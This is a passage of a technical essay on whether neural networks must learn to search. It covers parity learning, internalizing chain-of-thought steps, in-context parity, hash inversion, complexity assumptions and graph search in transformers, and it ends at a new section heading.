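A network trained only on the answer has to distinguish 12,870 possible sets of eight bits, while one also trained on the steps has seven much smaller problems. To predict x₁₇, it has to find the right pair among 16 bits, which form 120 pairs. For x₂₃, the 22 earlier values form 231 pairs. The whole tree has 1,211 pairs to consider. The gap widens quickly with size. For 32 bits hidden among 64, there are about 97,000 pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets.

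Training can find each pair from averages over the examples. The product x₁₇·x₁·x₄ is +1 on every example, while the product of x₁₇ with any other pair of bits averages almost zero, so the gradient is noticeably larger for the attention weights on positions 1 and 4 than for the others. After one large update, attention settles on those two positions and averages their values, which gives 0 if they differ and ±1 if they agree. A fixed function then converts 0 to −1 and ±1 to +1, which is the product. The paper proves that a single update is enough for the whole tree, given somewhat more than n² examples and teacher forcing, which means the network receives the correct earlier steps as input when it predicts the next one.

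In the paper's experiments with 32 bits among 64, a model trained only on answers stopped improving almost immediately, and extra layers didn't help. A model trained on the steps also failed when it had to build on its own earlier steps. Mistakes accumulated, and its final answer never got better than chance. Training on the steps succeeded with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

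The resulting network does more work at run time than one that answers directly, but it doesn't search, because it computes seven products in a fixed order and never compares alternatives. Whoever wrote the training steps already knew the hidden bits, since x₁₇ alone identifies two of them.

Written steps also help with tasks other than parity. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied models that repeatedly apply one rule to produce the next symbol. If the rule is simple enough to learn from single steps, the number of examples needed with written steps doesn't depend on the length of the chain. With final answers only, it can grow at almost any rate up to linear in the length. Even linear growth is manageable, so the obstacle for parity is computational. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*,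 found a larger gap for an idealized learner that prefers small weights and solutions that tolerate small changes to them. Their upper bound on its error on new parity inputs grows linearly with length with written steps and exponentially without them. An upper bound doesn't prove that the learner would do badly without the steps.

Correct steps don't always help, though. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) considered two sources that reach the same answers by different steps. Either source alone is easy to learn from. But if each source covers only some of the inputs, and it is hard to predict which source covers which input, learning can become intractable again under standard cryptographic assumptions, even when every training example names its source.

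### Easy examples and altered inputs

Parity is unusual in that a very shallow network can compute it. A task that seems to need several steps at run time would be a better test of whether hard learning leads to search, and Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied one called k-fold composition. Their everyday illustration is a prompt which mentions that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks when John plays. The prompt leaves out that a quarterback plays football, so the model has to supply that link from its weights. In the formal version, k lookups in the weights alternate with k lookups in the prompt:

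f(σ, x) = σ_k(π_k(⋯ σ₁(π₁(x)) ⋯))

Every π and every σ is a reordering of the same N items. The prompt supplies the σs, while the πs are fixed and hidden.

About kN log N examples contain enough information to determine the hidden reorderings. But Wang and colleagues proved that any learner limited to statistical queries needs either N^{Ω(k)} queries or a tolerance as small as N^{−Ω(k)}, where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. In practice, such a learner needs time or data exponential in k. As with parity, partial solutions are almost uncorrelated with the right answer.

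A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can still compute the function. Its first layer looks up one link of the chain from every starting point. Each later layer joins pairs of the segments found by the layer before it, which doubles the distance covered. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution if training starts with one-link problems and repeatedly doubles the number of links. The number of examples needed then grows only polynomially with N and k.

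Mixing all the lengths from the start also works. A layer gets no useful gradient until the layer below it produces something informative, so the network learns the lengths in order anyway. In one experiment, a standard transformer failed when trained on four-fold problems alone, but 100,000 examples of one-, two- and four-fold problems were enough for it to succeed.

Here a network needs several rounds of computation to answer, but it doesn't search. Each lookup has exactly one result, so the network never has to choose between continuations.

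Altered inputs can do the same job as easier questions. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained a two-layer network on the parity of 12 bits among 25, with 10% of the labels flipped. They added eleven "hints" to each input, namely the parities of the first one, two, three and so on of the hidden bits. They then replaced the hints with zeros one at a time. Direct training failed, but this schedule produced a network that could compute the parity from the original bits alone. A random mixture of all the stages also worked. (Medvedev and colleagues, who studied such cases more generally, call them "positive distribution shift": training on different data from the data that matter makes the original problem learnable.)

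### Moving written steps into one forward pass

The hint experiment is an example of internalization, in which training teaches a model to carry out a multi-step procedure in fewer steps or a single forward pass. The usual method for language models is to train on full chains of thought, then gradually delete steps from the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this works for parity in a simplified one-layer transformer.

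They used running parities instead of a tree. In the eight-bit example, with bits again written as 0 and 1, the first step is the value of bit 1, the second is the parity of bits 1 and 4, the third adds bit 6, and so on until the eighth gives the answer. The network first learns to write all eight steps. Training then drops the first step, so the network has to go straight from the input to the parity of bits 1 and 4. It can already compute bit 1 directly, so it only has to find one more bit. Each later phase removes another step and requires one more bit, much as each product in a staircase introduces one new variable.

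After the last phase, the relevant weights are −1 on the eight hidden positions and 0 everywhere else. The network sums the weighted bits and applies a zigzag function that is 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. On the example input the sum is −4, so the output is 0, for even. The theorem guarantees the right answer on all 2ⁿ possible inputs, with an amount of computation that grows polynomially with n. The setup used in the proof makes learning much easier. The zigzag function is fixed in advance and attention depends only on position, so the network has to learn only which bits count. Training also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, though this turned out to be unnecessary in an experiment with 9 bits among 20.

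This is a very clear case of a network learning a computationally hard task by an indirect route. After training, the network computes a sum of eight bits, with no trace of the written steps or of a search.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, deleted the binary tree one whole level at a time. The eight-bit example takes three stages. With all the steps visible, the first layer learns to compute x₁₇ to x₂₀. Those four values are then removed from the training examples, and the second layer learns x₂₁ and x₂₂. Finally, those two are removed and the third layer learns the answer. In general the method needs log₂ k stages, whereas deleting steps one at a time would take k − 1. Huang and colleagues proved that one update per stage is enough, and tested the method on 16 bits among 30 with a four-layer network. The loss jumped each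 time a level was removed, then fell back almost to zero. The trained network was 100% accurate, and each layer's attention was concentrated on the correct pairs.

A network can learn to compute the same parity as a sum in one layer or as a tree spread over several. Huang and colleagues assigned each level of the tree to a layer in advance, using fixed gates and a special attention mask, so their result doesn't show that networks naturally preserve the steps of their reasoning. Neither the one-layer network nor the tree network compares candidates.

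The point in training at which steps are removed also matters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analyzed training that removes steps without making sure that the network still represents them. If x₁₇ and x₁₈ are visible, x₂₁ depends on two values. If they are missing and the network hasn't retained them, x₂₁ depends jointly on four bits. The number of examples needed to learn a joint dependence on r values among m positions grows roughly as m^{2(r−1)}, which is m² for two values and m⁶ for four. With 20 positions, that is 400 against 64 million, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Tsilivis and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof because the network can already compute each step directly by the time the step is removed. Li and colleagues instead trained the hidden states to match the missing steps. Their models performed about as well as models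 that wrote the steps out, and ran 54.4 times faster.

### What internalization costs

Outside the simplified setting of the proof, internalized networks were fragile. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on semiautomata, machines that update an internal state each time they read a symbol. Most of these were counters that add up numbers and wrap around at some value n, as a clock does at twelve. Parity is the case n = 2. The networks had to give the final state after 15, 20 or 25 symbols, and a run counted as a success if the network got more than 95% of test sequences right.

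Networks failed when trained on final states alone but succeeded when trained with every intermediate state written out, even on sequences made up mostly of large numbers, which were rare in training. Networks trained to internalize these steps were often perfect on familiar kinds of sequence, sometimes with only one layer, but much less likely to succeed on unusual ones. In runs with counters that wrap around at three and four, accuracy on unusual sequences fell as more steps were removed from training.

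The results suggest that the networks learned parallel shortcuts of the kind Liu and colleagues described, rather than moving the written steps into successive layers. If they had moved the steps into layers, extra depth should have helped most. But with the total number of weights held roughly constant, wider networks did better than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly even though they had a layer for every step. Counters that wrap around at a prime were harder to internalize, with networks doing worse on 11 and 13 than on 14, 15 and 16. A transformer can count modulo 12 relatively easily by counting modulo 3 and modulo 4 in parallel, and Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that such splitting explains the pattern. It can't explain all of it, since 16 is a power of a single prime and doesn't split up in this way.

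Training on a mixture of long and short chains partly avoids this drawback. One model trained this way was given a signal for how long its answer should be, so it could either answer directly or write out every state. It did better on unusual sequences when it wrote out every state. The model trained by gradually deleting steps couldn't recover the ability to write out every state.

### Searching first and amortizing later

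In nearly all of these cases, someone who already knew the rule supplied the steps, the hints or the easier problems. The argument from hardness to search is stronger when nobody knows the rule. A system may then have to search for good answers, perhaps in writing, before it can learn to produce them without searching. If so, search at run time would be a necessary stage in learning, even if the final network no longer needed it.

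Game-playing programs have worked like this for decades. Tsilivis and colleagues cite Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and then adjusted its formula for judging positions to match what it found. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned from its own tree search in the same way as Leela, and each improvement in the network made the next round of search stronger.

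Games suit this method because a search guided by a mediocre network still finds somewhat better moves than the network alone, so the network always has something to learn from. Parity doesn't allow such gradual improvement, and writing out steps doesn't change that. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, using a chain of 16 linked parities. A small language model had to write two bits per link. It could choose the first bit freely, but the second had to be the parity of that bit, an input bit and the previous result. A random answer in the right format is correct with probability 2⁻¹⁶, or about one in 65,000.

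Amani and colleagues first trained the model on 1,024 worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself. The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount for getting the format right. They then revealed most of a correct solution, asked the model only for the end, and revealed less as it improved. With this method, the model learned the task in under 700 rounds. When only the last link is missing, a guess is right about half the time, so rewards are frequent. The model learned by trying things out in writing, but only after someone who had the solutions had divided the search into small pieces.

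It also matters whether the model itself does the searching. AlphaGo Zero and Leela both ran their tree search outside the network. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a hundred attempts without comparing any of them, while the training procedure, or base optimizer, searches by selecting the ones that earned a reward. The model itself searches only if it compares candidates within a single chain of thought.

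Internalization also doesn't settle whether the final network still searches. Tsilivis and colleagues define it as a new network giving the same outputs as the old procedure in less time, which either a faster search or a direct mapping could do. For parity, the weights show that the network doesn't search. But a network trained to imitate a tree search might have learned only which moves the search tends to choose, or it might have learned to compare a few lines of play itself, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone.

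## Tasks whose hidden rule changes with every input

When the hidden bits of a parity never change, training can store them in the weights, and the trained network doesn't need to search for them. In-context parity prevents this by changing the hidden bits with every input. Each prompt contains labeled examples of a new parity, followed by one unlabeled string that the network has to label. Because the weights can't store the hidden bits in advance, the network has to infer the rule while it runs. The case that in-context parity forces search is therefore stronger than for any fixed parity, but it is incomplete, because some methods infer a parity without comparing candidate rules.

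### How many examples identify the rule

Suppose the label is the parity of two of the four bits, so there are six possible pairs, and the prompt contains the examples 1001 → 1, 1110 → 0 and 0010 → 1. The first example rules out the pair of bits 1 and 4 and the pair of bits 2 and 3, because both have parity 0. The second rules out the two remaining pairs that include bit 4. In the third, only bit 3 is a 1, so the pair must include bit 3, which leaves bits 1 and 3. If the unlabeled string is 1011, its label is therefore 0, because bits 1 and 3 are both 1.

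Since each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, the expected number left after m examples is

(C(n, k) − 1) / 2^m

If the rule depends on two hidden bits out of ten, there are 45 candidate rules, and after 10 examples about 0.04 wrong ones remain on average. If it depends on five bits out of twenty, there are 15,504 candidates. On average, about one wrong candidate remains after 14 examples and about 0.015 after 20. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a short prompt can contain enough information to identify one rule among thousands.

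### Testing all the candidates at once

With bits and labels written as +1 and −1, the fit between a candidate set T and the m examples is

s_T = (1/m) Σ_j y_j χ_T(x_j)

Each term is +1 if T gives the right label for example j and −1 if it doesn't. The true set scores exactly 1, while wrong sets score 0, give or take about 1/√m.

A transformer can compute these scores with its attention and feedforward layers. Once attention has brought each example's string and label together at one position, a feedforward layer (which processes every position separately) can calculate all 45 products y_j χ_T(x_j) at once. Attention then averages the products over the examples to get the 45 scores, and later layers pick the highest-scoring pair and apply it to the unlabeled string. More candidates require wider layers but hardly any extra depth. A layer that tests 15,504 candidates would be very wide but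 feasible, whereas a layer for ten bits hidden among a hundred would have to test 17 trillion.

This network searches, even though it contains no loop. It represents 45 candidate hypotheses and computes a score for how well each one fits the examples in the prompt, and the scores determine which hypothesis it uses. Each score comes from testing one hypothesis against those examples, unlike the final scores of an image classifier.

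### Answering by similarity

A small change to this network removes the search. Suppose it skips the selection step and lets all the candidates vote on the unlabeled string x, each with weight s_T. The total vote is

Σ_T s_T χ_T(x) = (1/m) Σ_j y_j K(x_j, x), where K(x_j, x) = Σ_T χ_T(x_j) χ_T(x)

K depends only on d, the number of positions at which the two strings differ. For pairs of bits in strings of length n, it equals ((n − 2d)² − n)/2. With ten bits, that is 45 for identical strings, 27 for strings that differ at one position and −5 for strings that differ at five. So a network can get exactly the same vote without representing any pair of bits, by comparing the new string with each example, weighting the example's label by K and adding up the results.

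The similarity vote works better on longer prompts. The true pair contributes 1 to the vote, and the other 44 add noise of typical size √(44/m), where m is the number of examples. With 139 examples, the noise is about 0.56 and the vote is right about 96% of the time. With 10 examples, the noise is about 2.1 and the vote is right only about two-thirds of the time, although a network that picked the best-fitting pair would almost always be right. In general, the vote needs about as many examples as there are candidates. A high score is therefore weak evidence of search on a long prompt and much better evidence on a short one.

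A cruder method, nearest-neighbor guessing, copies the label of the most similar example. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so with 139 examples there is a 78% chance that at least one differs from the new string in at most one position. When only two of the ten bits count, flipping a random bit changes the answer one time in five. Including cases where the nearest example is further away, the method's accuracy is about 79%. With twenty bits there are over a million strings, so the nearest example is usually several flips away and the guess is little better than chance.

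### Elimination, and what noise does to it

If every label is correct, the network could also treat the examples as equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination, which doesn't involve comparing candidates. At the sizes above, elimination needs ten independent equations for ten bits and twenty for twenty, which is hardly more examples than search needs. It needs many more than search when most bits are irrelevant. If only two bits out of a hundred matter, there are 4,950 candidates, and 20 examples leave about 0.005 wrong ones on average. Elimination needs a hundred independent equations. With only 20, it leaves at least 2⁸⁰ possible solutions, and the network would still have to find the one that involves only two bits. The similarity vote is useless here too. A short prompt with many irrelevant bits is therefore a better test of search than the ten-bit task, even when every label is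 correct.

The usual way to block elimination is to flip some of the labels at random, so that errors build up as the learner adds equations together. If each label is wrong with probability η, a sum of L labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^L / 2

With a noise rate of η = 10%, a sum of ten labels is right about 55% of the time, and a sum of twenty barely more than half the time. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) shows that plain elimination works when the noise rate is below roughly 1/n, because a sum of n labels then usually contains no mistakes. Testing candidates is much more robust, since 10% noise lowers the true set's average score from 1 to 0.8 while wrong sets still score around 0, and a somewhat longer prompt can separate them.

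Elimination can still work with noisy labels when the problem is small. A learner can pick ten independent examples, solve them as if all their labels were correct, and check the solution against the remaining examples. With 10% noise, all ten labels are correct about 35% of the time, so about three attempts are usually enough. For a hundred bits, it would take nearly 38,000. This version of elimination is a search because each attempt proposes a hidden set and tests it.

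Even with noise, an algorithm can find the hidden set of bits without guessing sets and testing them. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman adds pairs of examples that agree on a whole block of bits, which cancels that block, and repeats this with other blocks until a single bit is left. Each final sum combines relatively few examples, so a little signal survives the noise, and a majority vote over many such sums shows whether the remaining bit is in the hidden set. *The Learning Stabilizers with Noise Problem* (Poremba, Quek and Shor, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as 2^{O(n/log n)} for n unknown bits at a constant noise rate. It also needs about that many examples, far more than a prompt could hold when n is large. A variant by Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than n examples, but takes 2^{O(n/log log n)} steps.

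### Whether the lower bounds apply inside the network

A network that reads labeled examples and predicts a new label is itself a learner. If it could use the examples only through noisy averages, the statistical-query bound would apply to its forward pass, and it would need about C(n, k)τ² queries. This restriction looks plausible because attention computes averages over positions.

The query bound limits training, which uses averaged gradients, much more than it limits what the trained network can do with a prompt. The trained network is not restricted to noisy averages. Attention can pick out a single example, and a later layer can combine it with another, as elimination requires. Even an average can preserve the details of individual examples if the network computes it precisely enough.

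The bound doesn't transfer neatly to training on this task either. There is only one target, the function that maps every prompt to its answer, so training has no list of hidden candidates to rule out. The signal is still weak. If we know how similar two strings are, the label of one helps predict the label of the other, but the average squared correlation is only 1/C(n, k). That is 1/45 for two bits among ten and 1/15,504 for five among twenty. The similarity vote uses these same correlations. A similarity rule may therefore be the easiest thing for gradient descent to learn first, but on larger tasks even that rule provides very little signal to start from. This is a guess based on the size of the signal.

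Even a proof that every algorithm for noisy parity takes exponential time wouldn't show that a network solving the task proposes and tests candidates. The network would have to do a great deal of work, but that work needn't be search, as the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman shows. A bound on how running time grows also doesn't constrain how a network handles only 45 candidates, since almost any method can do so in a few thousand operations.

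Even an algorithm that uses candidates may work with partial answers rather than complete ones. Suppose each label is the parity of four hidden bits out of thirty, with no noise. There are 27,405 sets of four bits but only 435 pairs. An algorithm can store a list of each pair's parity on every example, then look for two lists whose XOR equals the labels. Someone who inspected a network for 27,405 complete hypotheses would miss this search.

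Bounds on restricted kinds of algorithm can also be misleading. Bangachev studies a related problem where each equation involves only k randomly chosen bits, while the secret can involve any number of them. A standard method based on low-degree polynomials predicts that the problem is hard at every noise level when there are fewer than about n^{k/2} equations. Bangachev describes simple algorithms that succeed in part of this range when the noise is low. One of them keeps the equations that have exactly two bits outside a small group and treats each equation as an edge in a graph. Adding the equations around a cycle cancels the outside bits, and elimination then solves for the bits in the small group. The prediction failed because it didn't cover algorithms that use elimination, and a prediction about what a transformer must do could fail in the same way.

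### What trained networks learned

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers from scratch, along with four other kinds of network. Every training sequence contained examples of a newly drawn rule, and the network had to predict each label from the examples before it. Their main measure was accuracy on the last label, averaged over 1,280 sequences.

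Transformers scored 100% on conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1". On parities, with 140 examples per sequence, they did no better than chance or barely better:

| Method | 2 of 10 bits | 3 of 20 bits | Any subset of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.7% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 51.1% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| Nearest neighbor | 81.7% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
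| Feedforward network trained by gradient descent | 100.0% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

The prompts contained enough information to identify the hidden rule. A feedforward network that learned a single ten-bit parity by ordinary gradient descent needed no more than 140 examples, and Gaussian elimination could have solved the twenty-bit tasks. The transformers could also have scored higher without search. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained them to reproduce the nearest-neighbor rule on ten-bit strings, the transformers scored 100%. Using that rule on parity would have raised their score from 53.7% to about 82%. Training therefore found neither search nor an easy shortcut that the network could represent.

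In another experiment in the same study, Bhattamishra and colleagues began each sequence with a "teaching sequence", a few examples chosen to identify the rule uniquely. For a sparse parity, k examples are enough. For instance, a string whose only 1 is at a hidden position has the label 1, which reveals that position. With these examples, transformers labeled the later strings perfectly. They could therefore store a new parity while reading a prompt and apply it to new strings, but they hadn't learned to find the parity from random examples, which is the part that might have required search.

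The failure depends on the architecture. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the same task, with two bits out of ten and 140 examples per prompt. They trained networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters for 500,000 steps each, on batches of 64 prompts. The transformer again did no better than guessing, but Mamba learned the task. Mamba reads a prompt in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which it updates in a way that depends on the current input. A hybrid called MambaFormer, which replaces a transformer's feedforward blocks with Mamba blocks, also learned the task.

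Mamba could have succeeded at 140 examples either by searching or by using a version of the similarity vote, which should reach about 96% with a prompt this long. To search, it could keep 45 running tallies, one for each pair of bits, and update them all with every example, which would be the parallel test described above. Accuracy after 10 or 15 examples would better distinguish the two explanations, and so would a test with two bits hidden among a hundred. A running summary isn't sufficient by itself, since the LSTM of Bhattamishra and colleagues had one and failed.

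Later theory suggests how Mamba can infer a hidden rule without comparing candidates. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, considered labels of the form

y ≈ g(⟨β, x⟩)

Here x is a list of Gaussian numbers, β is a hidden direction that changes with every prompt, and g is a fixed polynomial. The label depends only on how far x extends in the hidden direction. The paper proves that gradient-based training can teach a simplified one-layer Mamba, followed by a small feedforward network, to predict new labels from the examples in the prompt. The Mamba layer compares the features of each example with those of the new input, weights the result by a transformed version of the example's label, and adds up the contributions. This refines the similarity vote, because training also teaches the network which features tend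 to matter across prompts. The hidden direction affects the sum even though the network never lists possible directions.

Oh and colleagues compare this performance with that of nonlinear transformers, which earlier work had shown to beat a lower bound for correlational queries (averages of the label times some function of the input). This is possible partly because a nonlinear transformation of the label can reveal information that the raw label hides. Such a transformation doesn't help with parity, because a label with only two possible values contains the same information however the network transforms it. A nearly right direction also gives nearly right predictions for these smooth targets, whereas a nearly right set of bits predicts parity no better than chance. These differences mean that the theorem doesn't explain Mamba's success on parity, though it does show that networks can learn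 to learn from a prompt.

### Hash inversion

Inverting a hash function is a more extreme example of a task that search can solve but a network may never learn through training. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input into 256 bits that look random. Computing the hash is quick, but the function's designers intended that nobody could recover the input much faster than by trying possibilities one by one. Suppose a network receives the hash of a random 40-bit string and has to return the string. A short program on a modern high-end graphics card can do this within minutes by hashing each of the 1.1 trillion possible strings and comparing the results with the given hash.

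A network that searched internally for the input behind a SHA-256 hash would need to implement all 64 rounds in its weights, propose inputs, and compare their hashes with the target. Having 63 rounds would be no better than having none, because one missing round changes the output beyond recognition, so gradient descent would have no partial success to build on. Even a perfectly constructed network couldn't compute a trillion hashes in one forward pass, and storing all the answers in a table instead would take about 5.5 terabytes.

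Shrinking the task doesn't help much. There are about a million 20-bit strings, but the complete table fits in less than 3 megabytes, so a network of moderate size could memorize it and answer by recall. Long inputs have too many possibilities for the network to memorize or search internally, so it is hard to find a length at which ordinary training would plausibly produce a network that inverts the hash by searching.

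Participants in an online forum discussion about learned optimizers debated a game built on SHA. One of them was unsure whether a network could learn even a one-player version with random inputs. A network could memorize the whole table in the limit, and this participant wouldn't have been surprised to see some accuracy without memorization. There is good reason to doubt this for a full-strength hash, because accuracy above chance on unseen inputs would be a weakness in SHA, and cryptographers have been looking for such weaknesses for decades.

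Another participant described a child who solved new logic puzzles by trial and error, with a lot of backtracking, and gradually learned to recognize solutions at a glance. When the puzzles got harder or changed in kind, she went back to trial and error. Her intuition could grow because the puzzles had patterns in common. Designers of hash functions try to remove every such pattern, so a learner can't move from trial and error to intuition. The child could already search when she opened her first puzzle, but a network trained by gradient descent would first have to learn how to search, from the same feedback that gives it no partial credit.

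### Which hardness assumptions still stand

An argument that a network must search holds only if no alternative exists, and for most tasks this is an unproven assumption. Statistical-query bounds are an exception, because no new algorithm can overturn them. However, most results that would limit a forward pass depend on unproven assumptions, and several assumptions of this kind have been challenged in 2026.

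The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Whether P = NP is still an open question, so 3-SAT may have no polynomial-time algorithm. Anyone who argues that a network needs exponential search to solve logic puzzles can no longer rely on the hypothesis.

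Learning parity with noise still appears to be hard. In its standard form, any number of the n bits may count and the labels are wrong at some fixed rate. Poremba and colleagues report that researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for ordinary or quantum computers. They also note that a variant of the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, so a proof of P ≠ NP probably wouldn't establish that noisy parity is hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the problem's hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography and describe it as a central open question whether typical cases can be proved hard by assuming that the worst cases are, though earlier researchers had established partial links. The difficulty disappears when only a small number k of the bits count, because testing every candidate takes about n^k steps. Finding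 two such bits among ten is easy with or without noise.

Learning with errors, a related problem that underlies much modern cryptography, replaces the bits of noisy parity with larger whole numbers and the flipped labels with small numerical errors. Some versions of it have become less secure. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves certain versions with extra algebraic structure in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, points out that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured versions. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also considers the generic problem unbroken.

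The new algorithm doesn't let an ordinary neural network solve these problems without searching, because the network isn't a quantum computer. The result does show how extra structure can let a cleverer method replace a computation that looked unavoidable. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also have unpublished cryptographic findings, and that these prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency.

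## How much search fits in one forward pass

A network can solve in-context parity in a few layers because it can test all 45 pairs of bits at once. In chess, a player has to work out the position after a move before judging a reply to it, and a wider layer doesn't change that order. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore handle many candidates in parallel, but it can do only a fixed number of steps that each depend on the one before. How severely this limits search depends on how many of a task's steps have to happen in order, which for some tasks is much fewer than it seems.

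### Doubling the length of known paths

Theorists usually study this question with graphs. A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them, and the reachability problem is to determine whether a chain of edges leads from one node to another. In chess, for example, positions are nodes and moves are edges. Someone at one node who wants to reach a goal must choose among the edges leaving that node, some of which lead to dead ends. The lookahead is the number of steps ahead they must examine to choose the next step correctly.

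Suppose the graph contains the path A → B → C and so on up to I, which is eight steps long. Following it edge by edge takes eight dependent steps, but a network can do better. One layer records where every node leads in one step. The next layer joins A → B to B → C, and at the same time joins C → D to D → E, so the network now has two-step paths from every starting point. Another layer joins those into four-step paths, and one more connects A to I. If R_r(u, w) means that w is at most r steps from u, each layer computes

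R_{2r}(u, w) = OR over all v of [ R_r(u, v) AND R_r(v, w) ]

Ten such rounds cover paths of 1,024 steps. The k-fold composition task of Wang and colleagues allowed the same trick, but each lookup there had only one result. In a branching graph, the network has to keep a set of reachable nodes for each starting point. If it then checks which of A's neighbors can reach the goal and picks one that can, it has searched, because it has evaluated candidates by what lies beyond them, without any loop or backtracking.

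Doubling the search depth with each layer works when the prompt lists the whole graph, but a chess position doesn't come with a list of all later positions. With thirty legal moves per position, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and about 656 billion of eight. Going from four moves to eight would need only one more layer, but the network would have to keep track of 810,000 times as many sequences. Unless it ignored most moves, it would run out of width long before it ran out of depth.

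### Depth-first search with one, two or more layers

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, worked out what each layer adds for depth-first search. The search keeps moving to an unvisited neighbor until there is none, then goes back one node and tries another branch. The prompt lists the edges of a graph with N nodes, along with the start and the target, and the transformer writes one move per forward pass.

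Even the simplest part of search, following one edge, is hard for a single layer. Suppose the prompt contains M edges, exactly one of them leaves the current node, and the network has to name the node it leads to. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a single layer can do this only if its representation size grows at least in proportion to M, which is of order N² in a dense graph with N nodes. The representation size is the number of attention heads times the width times the numerical precision, which is the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single position.

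An edge's source and target are at separate positions in the prompt, and with only one layer, the target's position contains no record of the source. Attention therefore can't pick out the right target and has to retrieve a summary from which any target can be recovered. The proof treats the network as a conversation between two people. One knows M secret bits, encoded in the targets, and the other knows from the sources which bit they need. If only the first person may speak, the message has to be about M bits long.

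A second layer removes this problem. The first layer copies each edge's source to its target's position, so that the whole edge is in one place. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to each neighbor of the current node and cancels the score of those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The search therefore moves to an unvisited neighbor if there is one and otherwise goes back. This needs a representation size of about N log N, which for 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, is 10,000 instead of a million. The second layer reduces how much information a layer has to move, but the weight matrices have about N² entries either way.

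The two-layer network does its searching in writing. Each forward pass only checks which neighbors are still unvisited, while the exploring and backtracking take place over many written moves. Deeper networks can also look ahead within a pass. In the construction for k ≥ 3 layers, the first layer copies sources and the second finds every node's immediate neighbors. The next k − 3 layers double the reach, and the last one tests which neighbors of the current node can get to the target. The lookahead is

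L = 1 + 2^{k−3}

where the extra 1 is the step to the neighbor. It comes to 2 for three layers, 9 for six and 513 for twelve.

The figure of 513 shows what is possible in principle, but the network would be impractical to build as described. Its attention can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike that of most language models. It also counts paths instead of just recording whether one exists, and the counts multiply at every doubling. For 1,000 nodes and twelve layers, the paper's upper bound on these counts has more than 10,000 binary digits. The N log N formula holds only because it treats k as a constant. The feedforward layers of an ordinary transformer could reset every positive count to 1 after each doubling, which would probably keep the counts from growing so large.

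A long lookahead doesn't guarantee an efficient search, either. Suppose that u leads to both v and the target g, and v also leads to g. With a lookahead of 2, both neighbors of u pass the test, so the network may go through v and take two moves where one would do. Ma and Sojoudi call what the network computes bounded reachability, and they analyze efficiency separately for a stronger rule that always picks the neighbor closest to the target. If n nodes are reachable from the start and n ≥ L + 2, the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves made is, in the worst case,

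(L + 1) / (2n − L − 3)

With 1,000 reachable nodes, that is about 0.1% for a lookahead of 1, 0.5% for 9, and 35% for 513. In the worst case, the target is one step beyond the lookahead and the search first explores a long dead end. Nobody has shown that the k-layer network can follow the stronger rule.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient descent can find the two-layer method, though in a much simplified setup. They fixed the first layer in advance and trained only the attention scores of the second. Every training example paired the same small graph, with its nodes renamed, with a correct record of a search that visits a node's neighbors one at a time and returns to the node after each. The trained network's worst-case error over all graphs with N nodes falls towards zero as training continues. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the error fell at the predicted rates on 64,325 search states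 from 300 random graphs. The hardest states, in which the current node had an edge back to the node the search came from, took about 500 times as much training to get right as the rest.

A network can learn to search from records of searches, and this works on unfamiliar graphs. But someone has to supply the procedure, as with the written steps for parity. The theorem doesn't cover the deeper networks that look ahead within a single forward pass.

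### Working out where one sequence leads

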